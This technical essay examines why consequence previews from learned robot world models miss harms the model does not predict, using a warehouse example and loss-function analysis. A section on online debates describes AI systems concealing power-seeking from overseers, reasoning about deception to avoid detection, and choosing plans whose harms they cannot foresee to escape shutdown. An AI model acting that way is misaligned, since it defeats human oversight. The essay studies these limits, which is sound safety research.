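# Unmodeled side effects in consequence previews from learned world models

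## How a planner previews its actions for a human reviewer

A robot can choose its actions by predicting their results with a learned world model, which is trained on data to predict what happens next given the current situation and an action. The planner runs possible action sequences through the world model and picks the one whose predicted outcome best fits the goal. Before the robot moves, the system can show the prediction to a person as a video, a diagram or text. This display is called a consequence preview, or preview, and the person who then approves or rejects the plan is the reviewer.

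A preview shows only what the world model predicts, so if the plan would break something and the model doesn't predict it, the reviewer won't see it in the preview. Several fields work on related problems. Planning researchers study how to keep machines from causing damage that nobody asked for. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, study how to get a model to report truthfully what it internally represents. Roboticists build displays of predicted motion, largely to catch a bad movement before it happens.

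In a hypothetical case, a warehouse robot has to haul a heavy cart from the loading dock to a storage bay. Its planner selects a route over a floor plate that covers a coolant pipe. The world model tracks the shelves, the people and the cart, but not the pipe. The preview shows the cart rolling past the shelves, keeping its distance from the people and arriving safely in the bay. The reviewer sees nothing wrong and approves the route, but the plate sags under the cart's weight and the pipe cracks.

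### From sensors to execution

The table follows the plan from the robot's sensors to the moving cart. Its symbols are simplified from those in *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a world model for planning from camera images.

| Stage | Input | Output | In the warehouse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensors | the physical scene | observation o | camera images of the aisle |
| Encoder | o | latent state z = e(o) | a compressed description of shelves, people and cart |
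| Learned world model | z and an action a | next latent state z′ = f(z, a) | the scene after one more push |
| Planner | the goal, candidate action sequences, predictions for each | one action sequence | the route over the floor plate |
| Rollout | z and the selected sequence | a chain of predicted latent states | the whole trip, step by step |
| Rendering | the rollout | preview V | a video of the cart reaching the bay |
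| Reviewer | V | approval or rejection | approval |
| Execution | the approved sequence | changes in the real world | the cart crosses the plate |

The latent state z is the compressed internal description on which the world model runs its predictions. In a learned model it is usually a block of unlabeled numbers. V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot-arm model in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), turns each camera frame into a 16-by-16 grid with 1,408 numbers in every cell, and no cell is labeled "shelf" or "pipe". The warehouse model tracks people in the sense that z takes different values when people stand in different places, and f carries those differences forward. It does not track the pipe under the floor, because z is the same with or without the pipe, or so close that the predictions come out alike. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how such systems fail, describes the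 internal state as a statistic that the model learns from past observations and actions. The survey does not assume that this statistic equals the physical state, and whether it suffices depends on the question at hand.

The function f is learned from recordings. V-JEPA 2-AC used just under 62 hours of video of one type of tabletop robot arm. Each action is the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening from one frame to the next, and training reduces the distance between the predicted and actual encodings of later frames. The formula z′ = f(z, a) is the simplest version of this. Zhou and colleagues give f several past latent states at once. Wang and colleagues write the output as a probability distribution, which can also cover the next observation, the reward, a safety cost and events such as the end of the task.

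Applying f repeatedly gives a rollout, a chain of predictions under one action sequence a₁, …, aₙ:

z₀ = e(o), z₁ = f(z₀, a₁), z₂ = f(z₁, a₂), …, zₙ = f(zₙ₋₁, aₙ)

Only the first step uses a real observation. From z₂ on, f takes its own previous output as input. The number of steps, n, is the horizon, and it is often short. It was one step when V-JEPA 2-AC was compared with a rival model on real robot arms, and five in an experiment in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026).

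The planner compares rollouts by scoring them. In DINO-WM, the user supplies the goal as an image, which the encoder turns into a latent state g. The score of an action sequence is the squared distance between the final state of its rollout and the goal, ‖zₙ − g‖², so lower is better. DINO-WM searches for a low-scoring sequence with the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of random action sequences, rolls each one out, keeps the few with the lowest scores, shifts its next draws toward those few, and repeats. V-JEPA 2-AC runs ten rounds of 800 sequences, so choosing each action takes 8,000 rollouts and 16 seconds on one graphics card. A preview of the winning plan would show the reviewer only one rollout, not the thousands that steered the search toward it.

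None of this requires a picture. The search runs on latent states, and a person cannot read those, so a separate decoder d has to turn them back into images:

V = (d(z₁), d(z₂), …, d(zₙ))

Zhou and colleagues treat their decoder as optional and train it separately from f to reconstruct camera images from latent states. It does not affect which plan the planner chooses. *DREAMSTEER* (2026), a method for steering robot policies with a latent world model, likewise decodes its rollouts into color frames for people to interpret. A system could replace the decoder d with a module that writes text or draws a diagram, and V would then be a description or a map.

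Designs differ most in how they execute plans, which affects what an approval covers. Many planners replan as they go. V-JEPA 2-AC carries out only the first action of its plan, then takes a new camera frame and searches again. The planner in *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) generates a longer run of future frames and acts on only the first few, while *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) describes a loop that executes the whole optimized sequence before planning again. With any of these, someone has to decide whether each new plan goes back to the reviewer or one approval covers the later plans too. In the warehouse, the reviewer approves the entire trip once and the robot follows the approved route.

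Some systems reverse the order of prediction and action. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a tutorial for roboticists, describes a two-stage design in which a video model first imagines a future and an inverse dynamics model then works out which actions would produce it. The home robot NEO, from 1X (2026), uses this design. It starts from a text prompt and one camera frame, takes 11 seconds to generate a five-second video of itself doing the task, and needs another second to extract the movements. Because the video comes before the actions, it shows a future the robot will try to reproduce, unlike V in the formula above, which shows what f predicts for actions already proposed.

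### Where people see previews now

Existing displays vary in how much of the outcome they show. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an operator a headset that draws the next second and a half of the gripper's intended path in the real workspace, so that the operator can take over before an expected error. It does not show what happens to the objects around the gripper. For NEO, 1X generated up to eight videos of the same task and executed the best, and the company notes that a person can make this choice by hand. In symbolic planning, where the model consists of explicit true-or-false facts, Nguyen and colleagues proposed in 2012 that the system generate a diverse set of plans and let the user choose. A program can also take the reviewer's place. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) covers systems that rank or revise candidate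 plans in imagination before execution. Other methods show people imagined behavior to train an agent on their judgments, rather than to have them approve a single plan.

### What counts as a side effect

A definition of side effects must include a pipe cracked by the haul, even though the model contains no pipe. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, define a side effect of a plan as any change in the real world that carrying out the plan causes and the goal did not explicitly prescribe.

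The phrase "in the real world" is a change from an earlier definition. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by an overlapping group of Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, defined side effects inside the planning model. A side effect was any fact that the plan changed from false to true, or from true to false, when that change was not part of the goal. This definition works as long as the model matches the world. Under it, the warehouse haul would have no side effect at the pipe, because the model contains no fact about the pipe that could change. Klassen and colleagues later dropped the assumption that the model matches the world, because a plan can have effects that an inaccurate model fails to predict.

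The definition of a side effect does not depend on whether the effect is good or bad. The cart's arrival in the bay is part of the goal, so it is not a side effect. Tire marks on the floor and a draft that moves some packing paper are side effects, though nobody minds them. Here, a harm is a side effect that damages something people have reason to protect. Deciding which side effects are harms is partly a matter of judgment. Klassen and colleagues concede that whether a side effect is negative can be hard to measure objectively, and they suggest looking at how it affects the abilities and well-being of others.

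### Five ways a harm can fail to register

Small changes to the warehouse case produce each of the ways in which a harm can get past a preview.

1. The model has no variable for the harm. This is the case as first told. Nothing in z differs between a sound pipe and a cracked one, so no rollout can contain the crack. Which variables a model ends up with depends on its sensors, its data and what its designers trained it to predict.
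2. The model has the variable but mispredicts the effect. Here z does register the pipe, and f wrongly predicts that the plate will bear the cart. The rollout contains a pipe, and the pipe is intact.
3. The harm falls outside the predicted time, area or sampled futures. The pipe might crack slowly and start to leak an hour after the rollout ends. Or the coolant might run into the next hall, which the model does not cover. If f gives a probability distribution, the plate might give way in one future out of fifty while the system samples a single future in which it holds.
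4. The model predicts the harm but the preview does not show it. The rollout encodes a cracked pipe. The decoder draws the aisle as the ceiling camera would see it, and from above the plate looks the same as before.
5. The preview shows the harm but the reviewer does not recognize it. A dark patch spreads from the edge of the plate in the video, and the reviewer takes it for a shadow.

Only items 1 to 3 are unmodeled side effects, which the world model fails to predict because it lacks the relevant variable, models the effect incorrectly, or covers too short a time or too narrow a scope. Item 4 is an unrendered harm, where the model's latent states contain the information but the preview does not show it. In item 5, the preview shows the information but the reviewer misinterprets it.

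Klassen and colleagues include both the missing variable and the mispredicted effect among six situations in which people give planners incomplete goals. If the model has no term for pipes, the person setting the goal cannot directly write "leave the pipe intact" into it. If the model has the term but wrongly rules out damage to the pipe, the person may see no need to include that instruction, and a plan could crack the pipe even if the goal forbade it.

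The survey by Wang and colleagues sorts failures by where they arise in a six-stage loop (data, state, prediction, planning, action and feedback). Hazards lost in the latent state belong to the state stage, and rollout errors and missed branches belong to the prediction stage. The survey treats human oversight as a condition at the edge of the loop and has no stage for rendering, so harms that are not rendered, or that the reviewer does not recognize, have no obvious place in the scheme.

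Sampled futures are a borderline case between items 3 and 4. A model that gives the plate a one-in-fifty chance of failing contains some information about the harm, and another fifty samples would probably include the failure. The harm still counts as unmodeled here because it occurs in none of the rollouts the system ran, and a decoder can draw only what a rollout contains. If the system had sampled the failure and then shown the reviewer a different future, the same harm would be unrendered.

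## Why a clean preview cannot rule out an unpredicted harm

A preview is clean when the reviewer finds nothing in it to object to. The warehouse reviewer had a clean preview, and the pipe still cracked. Sharper video or a more careful reviewer would not have prevented the crack, because nothing that went into the preview depended on the pipe.

### Two warehouses, one preview

The system computes the preview V from the model, the observation and the plan:

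V = F(M, o, a)

Here M stands for the encoder, the prediction function and the decoder together, o for the camera images, and a for the selected action sequence. The reviewer reaches a verdict from V and from k, which is everything the reviewer knows from other places:

verdict = r(V, k)

Suppose two warehouses look the same to the cameras, but the coolant pipe lies half a meter below the floor plate in warehouse A and directly under the plate in warehouse B. Both run the same trained model M and the cameras deliver the same images o, so the planner selects the same route a. The preview V is therefore the same too. (If the model samples its futures at random, each possible video has the same probability in both warehouses.) The cart then cracks the pipe in B but not in A.

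If k is also the same, so is the verdict. Either the reviewer approves both hauls and loses the pipe in B, or rejects both and gives up a harmless delivery in A. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the same point:

P(B | V) / P(A | V) = P(B) / P(A) × P(V | B) / P(V | A)

The last fraction is 1 because V is equally probable in both warehouses. A reviewer who thought B was one tenth as likely as A before watching the video should therefore think the same afterwards.

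The same problem can arise even when the model represents the pipe. Suppose that z encodes the pipe, and that f predicts a sound plate whenever the plate looks sound. Suppose also that the plate in A is solid and the one in B has a corroded underside. The two plates look the same on camera, so the model predicts an intact pipe in both cases, and the reviewer again sees the same video even though the outcomes differ.

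Reviewers can use their own knowledge to tell the two warehouses apart, but only if they know something that differs between them. Knowing that floor plates often cover pipes may lead a reviewer to reject in both warehouses instead of approving in both. That may well be the better policy, but it does not distinguish A from B. A reviewer who has read the building's drawings knows how deep the pipe lies, and can approve in A and reject in B. To recognize the danger, that reviewer still needs the preview video, which shows that the route crosses the plate.

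In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to end in disaster, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) applies the same reasoning to sensors. He writes that nobody knows a test of a webcam's input that, when passed, guarantees the safety of the people outside the picture. He calls this a fact about the environment and not about the AI acting in it. The warehouses fit that description, since the two videos would match even if the planner were far less capable than its reviewer.

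The argument shows that there can be a world like B for a given preview, but not how common such worlds are, so it doesn't mean the pipe will probably break. If nearly every plate in the building lies over a deep pipe, the depth of the pipes, rather than the preview, makes approving the route a good bet.

Previews can still be informative. Unlike the pipe, a person standing in the aisle changes the camera image, so z and the rollout change too. If f predicts the cart's path well, the video shows a collision when the person is there and none when the aisle is empty. A clean preview is then evidence that the cart will hit nobody. How much it lowers the overall chance of harm depends on how many of the possible harms are like the person and how many are like the pipe.

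### How far a clean preview lowers the probability

Suppose that 10% of the plans that reach a reviewer would cause a harm. The model predicts 70% of these harms and the preview shows them, and reviewers catch 90% of the harms shown. Reviewers use only the preview and never reject a harmless plan. These figures are illustrative.

Out of 1,000 plans, 100 are harmful. The previews show the harm in 70 of them, and reviewers reject 63 of the 70. The 937 approved plans consist of 900 harmless ones, 7 whose previews showed harm that reviewers missed, and 30 whose previews did not show the harm. So 37 of the 937 approved plans, or 3.9%, are harmful, which is a large improvement on the 10% rate among all plans.

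Perfect reviewers would catch all 70 and approve the other 930 plans, 30 of which (3.2%) would be harmful. The remaining harms are all unmodeled, so reviewers who rely on the preview cannot reduce their number.

With p for the prior probability of harm, c for the share of harms the preview shows and r for the share of those that reviewers catch, the general formula is:

P(harm | clean preview) = p(1 − cr) / (1 − pcr)

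The numerator counts the harmful plans that get through, and the denominator counts all plans that get through. The table gives the result for other values of c and r, with p fixed at 10%.

| Share of harms the preview shows | Probability of harm if reviewers catch 90% | Probability of harm if reviewers catch all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| 70% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| 90% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
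| 100% | 1.1% | 0% |

Starting from the 70% row, raising the model's coverage to 90% of harms helps more than making the reviewers perfect. Adding reviewers who watch the same preview can at most move the result toward the right-hand column, and it may not do even that. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". If he is right, a second reviewer will often mistake the same dark patch for a shadow.

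General caution does not lower the share of approved plans that are harmful either. If reviewers reject one clean-looking plan in ten at random, they approve about 843 plans, of which about 33 are harmful, and the share is still 3.9%. Outside knowledge does lower it. If reviewers know enough about the building to recognize 6 of the 30 unmodeled harms, they approve 931 plans, of which 31 are harmful. That share is 3.3%, nearly as low as with perfect attention to the screen.

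A clean preview slightly raises the probability that a plan carries an unmodeled harm. Before the review, 30 of 1,000 plans carried one, or 3.0%. The review removed 63 other plans and none of those 30, so the share rose to 30 of 937, or 3.2%.

The 70% is also an average over very different harms. Suppose the cart hits a person in 2% of plans, the preview shows 99% of these collisions, and reviewers catch 90% of the ones it shows. A clean preview then lowers the probability of a collision from 2% to about 0.2%. But if 1% of plans crack a buried pipe and the model has no variable for pipes, a clean preview leaves the probability of a cracked pipe at about 1%. Reviewers' trust in clean previews comes mostly from experience with harms like collisions, so it isn't warranted for pipes.

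The calculation assumes the 70% figure holds for the plans that reach the reviewer. But a planner chooses its plans by searching, and the search could lower it.

### Wentworth's argument and the replies to it

In *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) makes a related argument about any method of supervising an AI by watching how it reasons. He expects that an AI that kills everyone would do so as a side effect of some other project, without ever thinking about killing people, so an overseer would find no such thought. He compares this to the Hawaii chaff flower, which went extinct because people built things nearby with little or no thought for the plant. He guesses that more than 99% of the extinctions people cause happen this way, through construction, deforestation, pesticides or imported predators. To raise the alarm,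 the overseer would have to predict the consequences of a very complicated plan unaided.

Wentworth's overseer can inspect the AI's reasoning, while the warehouse reviewer sees only a video of its result, but the harm appears in neither. The AI in Wentworth's cases might be able to work out the harm but never does, whereas the warehouse model cannot work it out. The comments on his post mostly concern AIs that could work out the harm.

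Donald Hobson doubted that a capable AI would leave such things out. He wrote that an AI considering removing all the oxygen from the atmosphere would have a list of side effects that included the end of humanity. AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent with unlimited computing power, tracks every consequence of its actions, and a physical AI would have to approximate this by tracking the important ones. Wentworth answered, "Lazy data structures." In programming, a lazy data structure computes a value only when the program needs it, so an AI built this way would compute the effect on humans only if its plan depended on it. In the last reply of the exchange, Hobson wrote that the plan would depend on it, because human extinction could affect the AI's own goal in many ways and the AI would have to calculate them.

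Hobson has the stronger argument about extinction, which would interfere with almost any goal, but that argument weakens as the harm gets smaller. An AI has reason to track only what matters to its own objective, and a cracked coolant pipe makes no difference to whether the cart reaches the bay. A planner that used computation only where its goal required it would not track the pipe, as Wentworth says. Even if it did, someone would still have to extract that prediction from the model and show it to the reviewer.

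The commenter Buck also objected that a dangerous AI would have to think about its overseers. He argued that people will set up ways to notice an AI that is gathering power. If they fail to notice, the most likely explanation is that the AI worked to avoid detection, and an overseer could in principle find those thoughts. Buck granted that a powerful enough AI could ignore human resistance, as people building a house can ignore the ants on the site, but he thought this much less likely. Wentworth called this question the crux of their disagreement. He expects AGI to outmatch people by that much, and compared the situation to a political dispute in which he would quietly persuade the one or two officials who matter and ignore his opponents' protest.

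Rohin Shah broadly agreed with Buck and joked that Wentworth must have a very powerful AI in mind. Wentworth replied that his argument holds even for mildly superhuman AI. Shah then argued that an AI running on computers that people oversee and can switch off has to discard easy plans that would reveal its aims, such as openly asking for more resources. In his view, either it discards them because it expects people to react, which is thinking about deception, or training has given it habits that avoid such plans, which overseers might have noticed during training. Shah was more sympathetic to Wentworth's claim for an AI running on computers that nobody oversees. Wentworth did not answer this comment.

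This dispute is unresolved, but it matters little for previews. People would notice and resist a takeover, so a plan for one may need concealment. The warehouse plan needs none, because the floor plate already hides the pipe, and the planner finds the route without computing anything about the reviewer. At this scale, Wentworth's conclusion doesn't require a superhuman AI.

### Asking the AI

Buck also suggested that people simply ask an AI whether it is unaligned, whether letting it run will end with people losing control, or whether they will be happy with the outcome of the action it has just proposed. They could repeat the questions every five minutes if necessary. Buck thought that many misaligned AIs would find these questions easy well before they became powerful enough to kill everyone by accident, so a wrong answer would probably be deliberate.

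Wentworth first responded that nobody would ask. Buck and Ramana Kumar both disagreed, and they seem right, since asking takes no effort. His second, stronger response was that someone who typed the question into GPT-3, a language model of that period, would get the kind of text that tends to follow such a question on the internet. The answer would not be deceptive, but it would have nothing to do with whether the plan was safe. Wentworth expected later systems to fail in a similar way, because nobody knows how to train an AI to turn a question into a query to its own world model and turn the result back into plain language.

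Buck accepted the point about GPT-3 but rejected the general claim. In Buck's view, a model that answers questions well, as rated by human judges, would have to be thinking about deception to be dangerous. Buck did not have time to argue this in full. When asked about it later in the thread, Buck added that such a model would very probably not admit to deception, so people would need some way to examine its internals to benefit. This considerably weakens the original suggestion, which relied on the model's answers.

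GPT-3 is a dated example, since developers now train their models extensively to answer questions. But those answers may not reflect what a model internally represents. Kumar remarked that the missing training method sounded close to what researchers working on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) are looking for. Wentworth agreed that ELK researchers ask the right questions and said he would expect people to use a solution that worked well.

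Kumar also asked how the argument would apply to a serious safety effort instead of a careless one. Wentworth replied that oversight can fail in three ways: people do not ask, the AI's training has not connected the question to its world model, or people do not know which questions to ask. He said the last was closest to the post. If people ask only whether they will be happy with the outcome, they will miss effects that they would mind if they noticed them, but never will notice. Asking the AI which questions to ask does not solve this, because judging its answer takes the knowledge they lack.

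A reviewer can repair that question by asking about harms that people would mind if they knew of them. Wentworth anticipated such repairs and said that other gaps would remain. For unmodeled side effects, no wording is good enough. Suppose a module answers the reviewer's questions by consulting the model, the camera images and the plan. Those are the same in warehouse A and warehouse B, so the module gives the same answers in both, whatever the reviewer asks. An honest module would report in both that it predicts no damage.

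The commenter leogao distinguishes three ways an AI could cause human extinction. It may do so on purpose, as a means to something else. It may do so as a side effect that it foresees and does not care about, in which case a solution to ELK would expose the plan. Or it may fail to foresee the side effect, in which case a solution to ELK does not help. Some failures to foresee come from negligence, where the AI could have worked out the harm but did not, and others would happen even if the AI tried its hardest to prevent harm. The commenter adds that an AI that expects people to read its predictions and shut it down has an incentive to find plans whose harms it cannot foresee.

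### Rewarding criticism

William_S began by asking Wentworth's side why anyone should be able to get a working fusion generator out of an AI, and not just a design that looks right to people, if nobody can get it to say truthfully whether people will like an outcome. Kumar answered that a sensor or a test run can measure whether a generator works, and that an AI becomes competent by training against such measurements. No comparable instrument measures whether people will be happy with the result.

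William_S then proposed a reward that people could measure. The AI would write a critique of the proposed action and get 1 if readers concluded from it that they would be unhappy with the outcome, and 0 if they didn't. William_S recognized that the AI might learn to talk people out of good actions. Preventing this would take further mechanisms, such as a debate between AIs or repeated rounds of evaluation, and William_S judged the problem hard but potentially tractable. Wentworth did not reply to either comment.

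It deserved a reply because it bears directly on his claim that people do not know what to ask. A person who would never think of an objection can often recognize a good one when someone else makes it. In the warehouse, a critic might write that floor plates often cover pipes and that this cart may be too heavy for the plate. A reviewer who had not thought of pipes could then send someone to lift the plate and look.

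A critic that works only from M, o and a will still write the same critique in A and B, and neither critique will mention the pipe. A critic with general knowledge of buildings would raise the possibility of a pipe in both warehouses. That is a useful reason to check, but only the person who lifts the plate finds out which warehouse it is. If the critic's reward depends on how readers feel after reading the critique, an imaginary pipe is rewarded as highly as a real one unless somebody checks the floor first. Experiments are needed to find out how well critics do in practice and how much reviewers' own knowledge adds.

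### Whether checking a plan is easier than making one

Critics are useful only if people can judge an objection more easily than they can come up with it. In the wider debate about human review of AI plans, people disagree about whether plans are also easier to judge than to devise. Yudkowsky takes the pessimistic side. In an often-repeated claim, point 29 of *AGI Ruin*, he argues that people "cannot inspect an AGI's output to determine whether the consequences will be good", because those consequences depend on the real world, a huge domain that nobody fully knows. The neighboring points add that an AGI examines options that people cannot check, and that its most valuable plans would use facts about the world that people have not discovered. Later he imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who could read the drawing correctly and still not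 see why cold air comes out.

Yudkowsky limits this claim to AGI. He allows that people might fully understand the effects of an AI's actions in advance, but says that such an AI would be much weaker than humans in that domain. The warehouse planner is that weak, yet its reviewer still fails. The warehouse reviewer understands heavy carts and thin plates but doesn't know there is a pipe, whereas Yudkowsky's reviewer has the whole plan but lacks the science to follow it.

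Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calls the claim that humans couldn't verify an AI's most important proposals "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". In his experience of research and development, checking a solution is much easier than producing one in virtually every domain. He says he states most of his disagreements without argument, and he discusses this one only briefly.

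Much of the checking in research involves testing the thing itself. Engineers run a new chip, and programmers test new software. The reviewer of a consequence preview has to decide whether to approve a plan before anything has happened, based on the model's own prediction. So even if Christiano is right about research in general, that doesn't help the warehouse reviewer, who has only the video. It would help someone who lifts the plate or rolls a test weight across it, which is still much less work than planning the whole haul.

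Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, takes this to be the main difference between his views and Christiano's. He argues that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find a flaw that he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. The flaw did not influence his decision to buy, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix it. He thinks work delegated to AI will go wrong in the same way, because the people delegating it do not know what to pay attention to. He sees almost no chance that Christiano is basically right on this point, but still a significant chance that people will successfully hand most alignment work to AI.

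His evidence is his own impression of consumer goods, and one reply objects that closer study of popular products mostly turns up good qualities that the buyer had missed. Another reply, more useful for previews, argues that the only really risky outputs are those the reviewer feels sure of while overlooking a flaw, since the reviewer can reject or ask about outputs that leave them unsure. The commenter adds that a good reviewer seldom lets a risky one through. This doesn't hold for previews, because an unmodeled harm is missing from the preview, so a good reviewer will feel sure and approve the preview as readily as a bad one.

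In *No, We're Not Getting Meaningful Oversight of AI*, David Manheim (2025) hopes that better standards and rules will make it harder for developers and deployers to claim human oversight when none is taking place, or when it may not be possible at all. Previews make such claims easy to document. The operator of the 1,000 plans in the example could show an inspector 937 signed approvals, even though the preview gave the reviewer no way to see the harm in 30 of those plans.

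## What learned world models leave out

The example of 1,000 plans assumed that the model misses 30% of harms. In a real system, that share depends heavily on training. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the model's outputs fall from their targets. Training tends to keep a detail of the scene in the latent state if doing so lowers the loss. Other details may be lost or survive only by accident. Side effects lie outside the goal by definition, so a loss that measures only what is relevant to the goal does nothing to keep them in the model.

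### Models that reconstruct images

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn to act by practicing inside a learned world model. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. Its loss at each time step is, in simplified form:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

L_pred = −ln P(o | z) − ln P(u | z) − ln P(c | z)

Here o is the camera image, u is the reward (a score for how well the agent is doing) and c records whether the episode continues. Each term is small when the model, given the latent state z, assigns a high probability to what really happened. The term for o trains a decoder to reconstruct the image, so everything the camera sees affects this term.

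L_dyn and L_rep both measure the gap between the latent state that the model predicts before an image arrives and the one that the encoder computes from that image. L_dyn pulls the prediction toward the encoder's state, while L_rep pulls the encoder's state toward the prediction. An encoder can therefore reduce L_rep by dropping details that are hard to predict, though both terms have a floor that keeps it from dropping too much. A detail stays in z when it improves the redrawn image enough to outweigh the loss of predictability.

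Small objects contribute little to a pixel reconstruction loss. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and the loss is the sum of their squared errors. If the decoder gets the lighting of the whole aisle wrong by 0.05, which a person would hardly notice, the error is 10,000 × 0.0025 = 25. If it leaves out a crack that covers ten pixels and differs from the floor by 0.5, the error is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. Fixing the lighting therefore reduces the loss ten times as much as including the crack.

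In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) found this kind of loss in practice. They reproduced five agents that learn with world models and froze each world model. They had an outside controller, trained in the real game, play Pong inside each frozen model for up to 512 steps. They also trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model and scored it in the real game, where scores range from −21 to 21.

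| World model | An error in its rollouts | Score of the original agent | Score of the new policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DreamerV3 | the ball disappears | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | the player's paddle disappears | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | ball and paddle collide wrongly | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | the ball reverses for no reason | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | the game does not respond properly to actions | 18.7 | −21.0 |

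The ball went missing in Pong, even though it is the game's most important object. The drop in score was not limited to Pong. Although Lu and colleagues used only one training run per agent, the new policies for the four agents they tested did worse than the originals in 22 to 26 of 26 Atari games.

The rollouts looked consistent when the original agents' own policies drove the models, but the errors showed up under the outside controller. Lu and colleagues suggest that such a model mainly gives the agent extra practice close to what it already does, and that training never requires the model to be reliable elsewhere. They tested this idea by freezing the model partway through training, with mixed results. A preview normally shows the agent's own plan, so if they are right, a reviewer would mostly see the model where it works well and would learn little about how it behaves in unusual situations.

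Lu and colleagues also tried adding a loss on the ball's pixels, divided by the ball's area so that a small ball counted as much as a large one. Scores rose by 6 to 12 points for four of the models and not at all for STORM, and the best model still reached only −1.0. This method requires someone to specify beforehand which object matters, and Lu and colleagues add that it does not naturally extend to physical mechanisms that have no particular place in the image. To use it against side effects, designers would need to list the harms in advance, and the loss could not cover something like a buried pipe, which does not appear in the image.

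Researchers who build other kinds of models criticize reconstruction for keeping too much detail. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) describes it as devoting a model's capacity to pixel detail that is often irrelevant to control. Some of that detail is useful to a reviewer looking for side effects. A shelf that topples behind the cart doesn't affect the delivery, but it changes thousands of pixels, so a reconstruction loss pushes the model to predict it.

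### Models that predict only reward and value

MuZero is a game-playing system from DeepMind that plans with a learned model and never redraws the board or the screen. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, train it with this loss:

L = Σₖ [ℓ(uₖ, ûₖ) + ℓ(Gₖ, v̂ₖ) + ℓ(πₖ, p̂ₖ)] + b‖θ‖²

The sum runs over the current position and five imagined steps after it. At each step the model predicts the reward ûₖ, the value v̂ₖ (the total reward still to come) and the policy p̂ₖ (which moves look good). The targets are the actual reward uₖ from the game, an estimate Gₖ of the later reward, and the moves πₖ that a search found best. The last term keeps the parameters θ small. No term includes the observation, and Schrittwieser and colleagues point out that nothing requires the hidden state to match the true state of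 the environment. They consider this a strength because it greatly reduces what the model must store. MuZero matched the earlier program AlphaZero at Go, although only AlphaZero was given the rules.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the idea an exact form. Take a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to every state. A model predicts a reward u and a next state s′, from which a planner computes the update

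T[v](s) = E[u + γ v(s′)]

where E is the average over the actions of π and the model's predictions, and γ, a number below 1, discounts the future. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and functions, if they produce the same update for every policy and every function in the set.

Suppose two models of the warehouse both predict that the haul ends with the cart in the bay, but one predicts a cracked pipe and the other an intact one. Only delivery is rewarded, so both end states have the same value, say 10. With γ = 0.9, both models give u + 9. They are value equivalent, so a planner will choose the same route with either, and a loss that compares only rewards, values and policies is the same for both. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) presents the freedom to ignore whatever is unrelated to the task as the benefit of the approach, and it does benefit a model of limited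 size.

The definition also suggests how to make a model account for the pipe. If someone adds a function that gives the cracked pipe a lower number than the intact one, the two models are no longer equivalent. Grimm and colleagues prove that the class of equivalent models shrinks as the set of policies and functions grows, until only the true model is left, provided it was among the candidates. But this can take many functions, and a warehouse planner has perhaps one, which concerns the cart. In a world with 100 states and 4 actions, the transition probabilities contain 39,600 free numbers. Under the paper's bound, matching ten independent functions under four independent policies may still leave up to 36,000 of them undetermined, and the bound falls to zero only at 100 functions.

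Side effects that interfere with the task are a partial exception. If the plate sags so far that the cart gets stuck, the delivery fails and the reward drops, so even MuZero's loss would push the model to predict the sagging.

Value-equivalent models can also lose accuracy on the task itself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that nothing keeps a model accurate once the policy drifts from the behavior on which the model learned its values. One experiment suggests that the missing observation term contributes to this. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that adding a reconstruction loss to MuZero improved the model's fidelity but did not fundamentally change the role of planning.

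Many practical systems mix the approaches. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, train a model for simulated robot control, which a single configuration handles across 104 tasks, with a loss that adds a feature-prediction term to the reward and value terms:

L = ‖f(z, a) − e(o′)‖² + CE(û, u) + CE(q̂, q)

Here o′ is the next observation, q is the expected future reward, and CE is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error. TD-MPC2 is therefore not purely value equivalent. But the encoder e is trained jointly with the rest of the model, and Wang and colleagues, who group TD-MPC2 with MuZero, judge that rewards, tasks and search targets largely determine what such models preserve. Hansen and colleagues say they want a model that accurately predicts outcomes, but they define outcomes as returns, meaning accumulated reward, which is much narrower than what a reviewer means by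 the word.

### Models that predict learned features

DINO-WM, the camera-based planner from the first section, uses neither rewards nor reconstruction to train its predictions. Zhou and colleagues take an image encoder called DINOv2, already trained on a large collection of images, and freeze it. The rest of the model learns to predict the encoder's output for the next image:

L = ‖f(z, a) − e(o′)‖²

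If the encoder e produces nearly the same features for an intact plate and one with a hairline crack, the target is also nearly the same, so the loss stays low whether or not f predicts the crack. Training on this loss can correct f only on differences that e captures.

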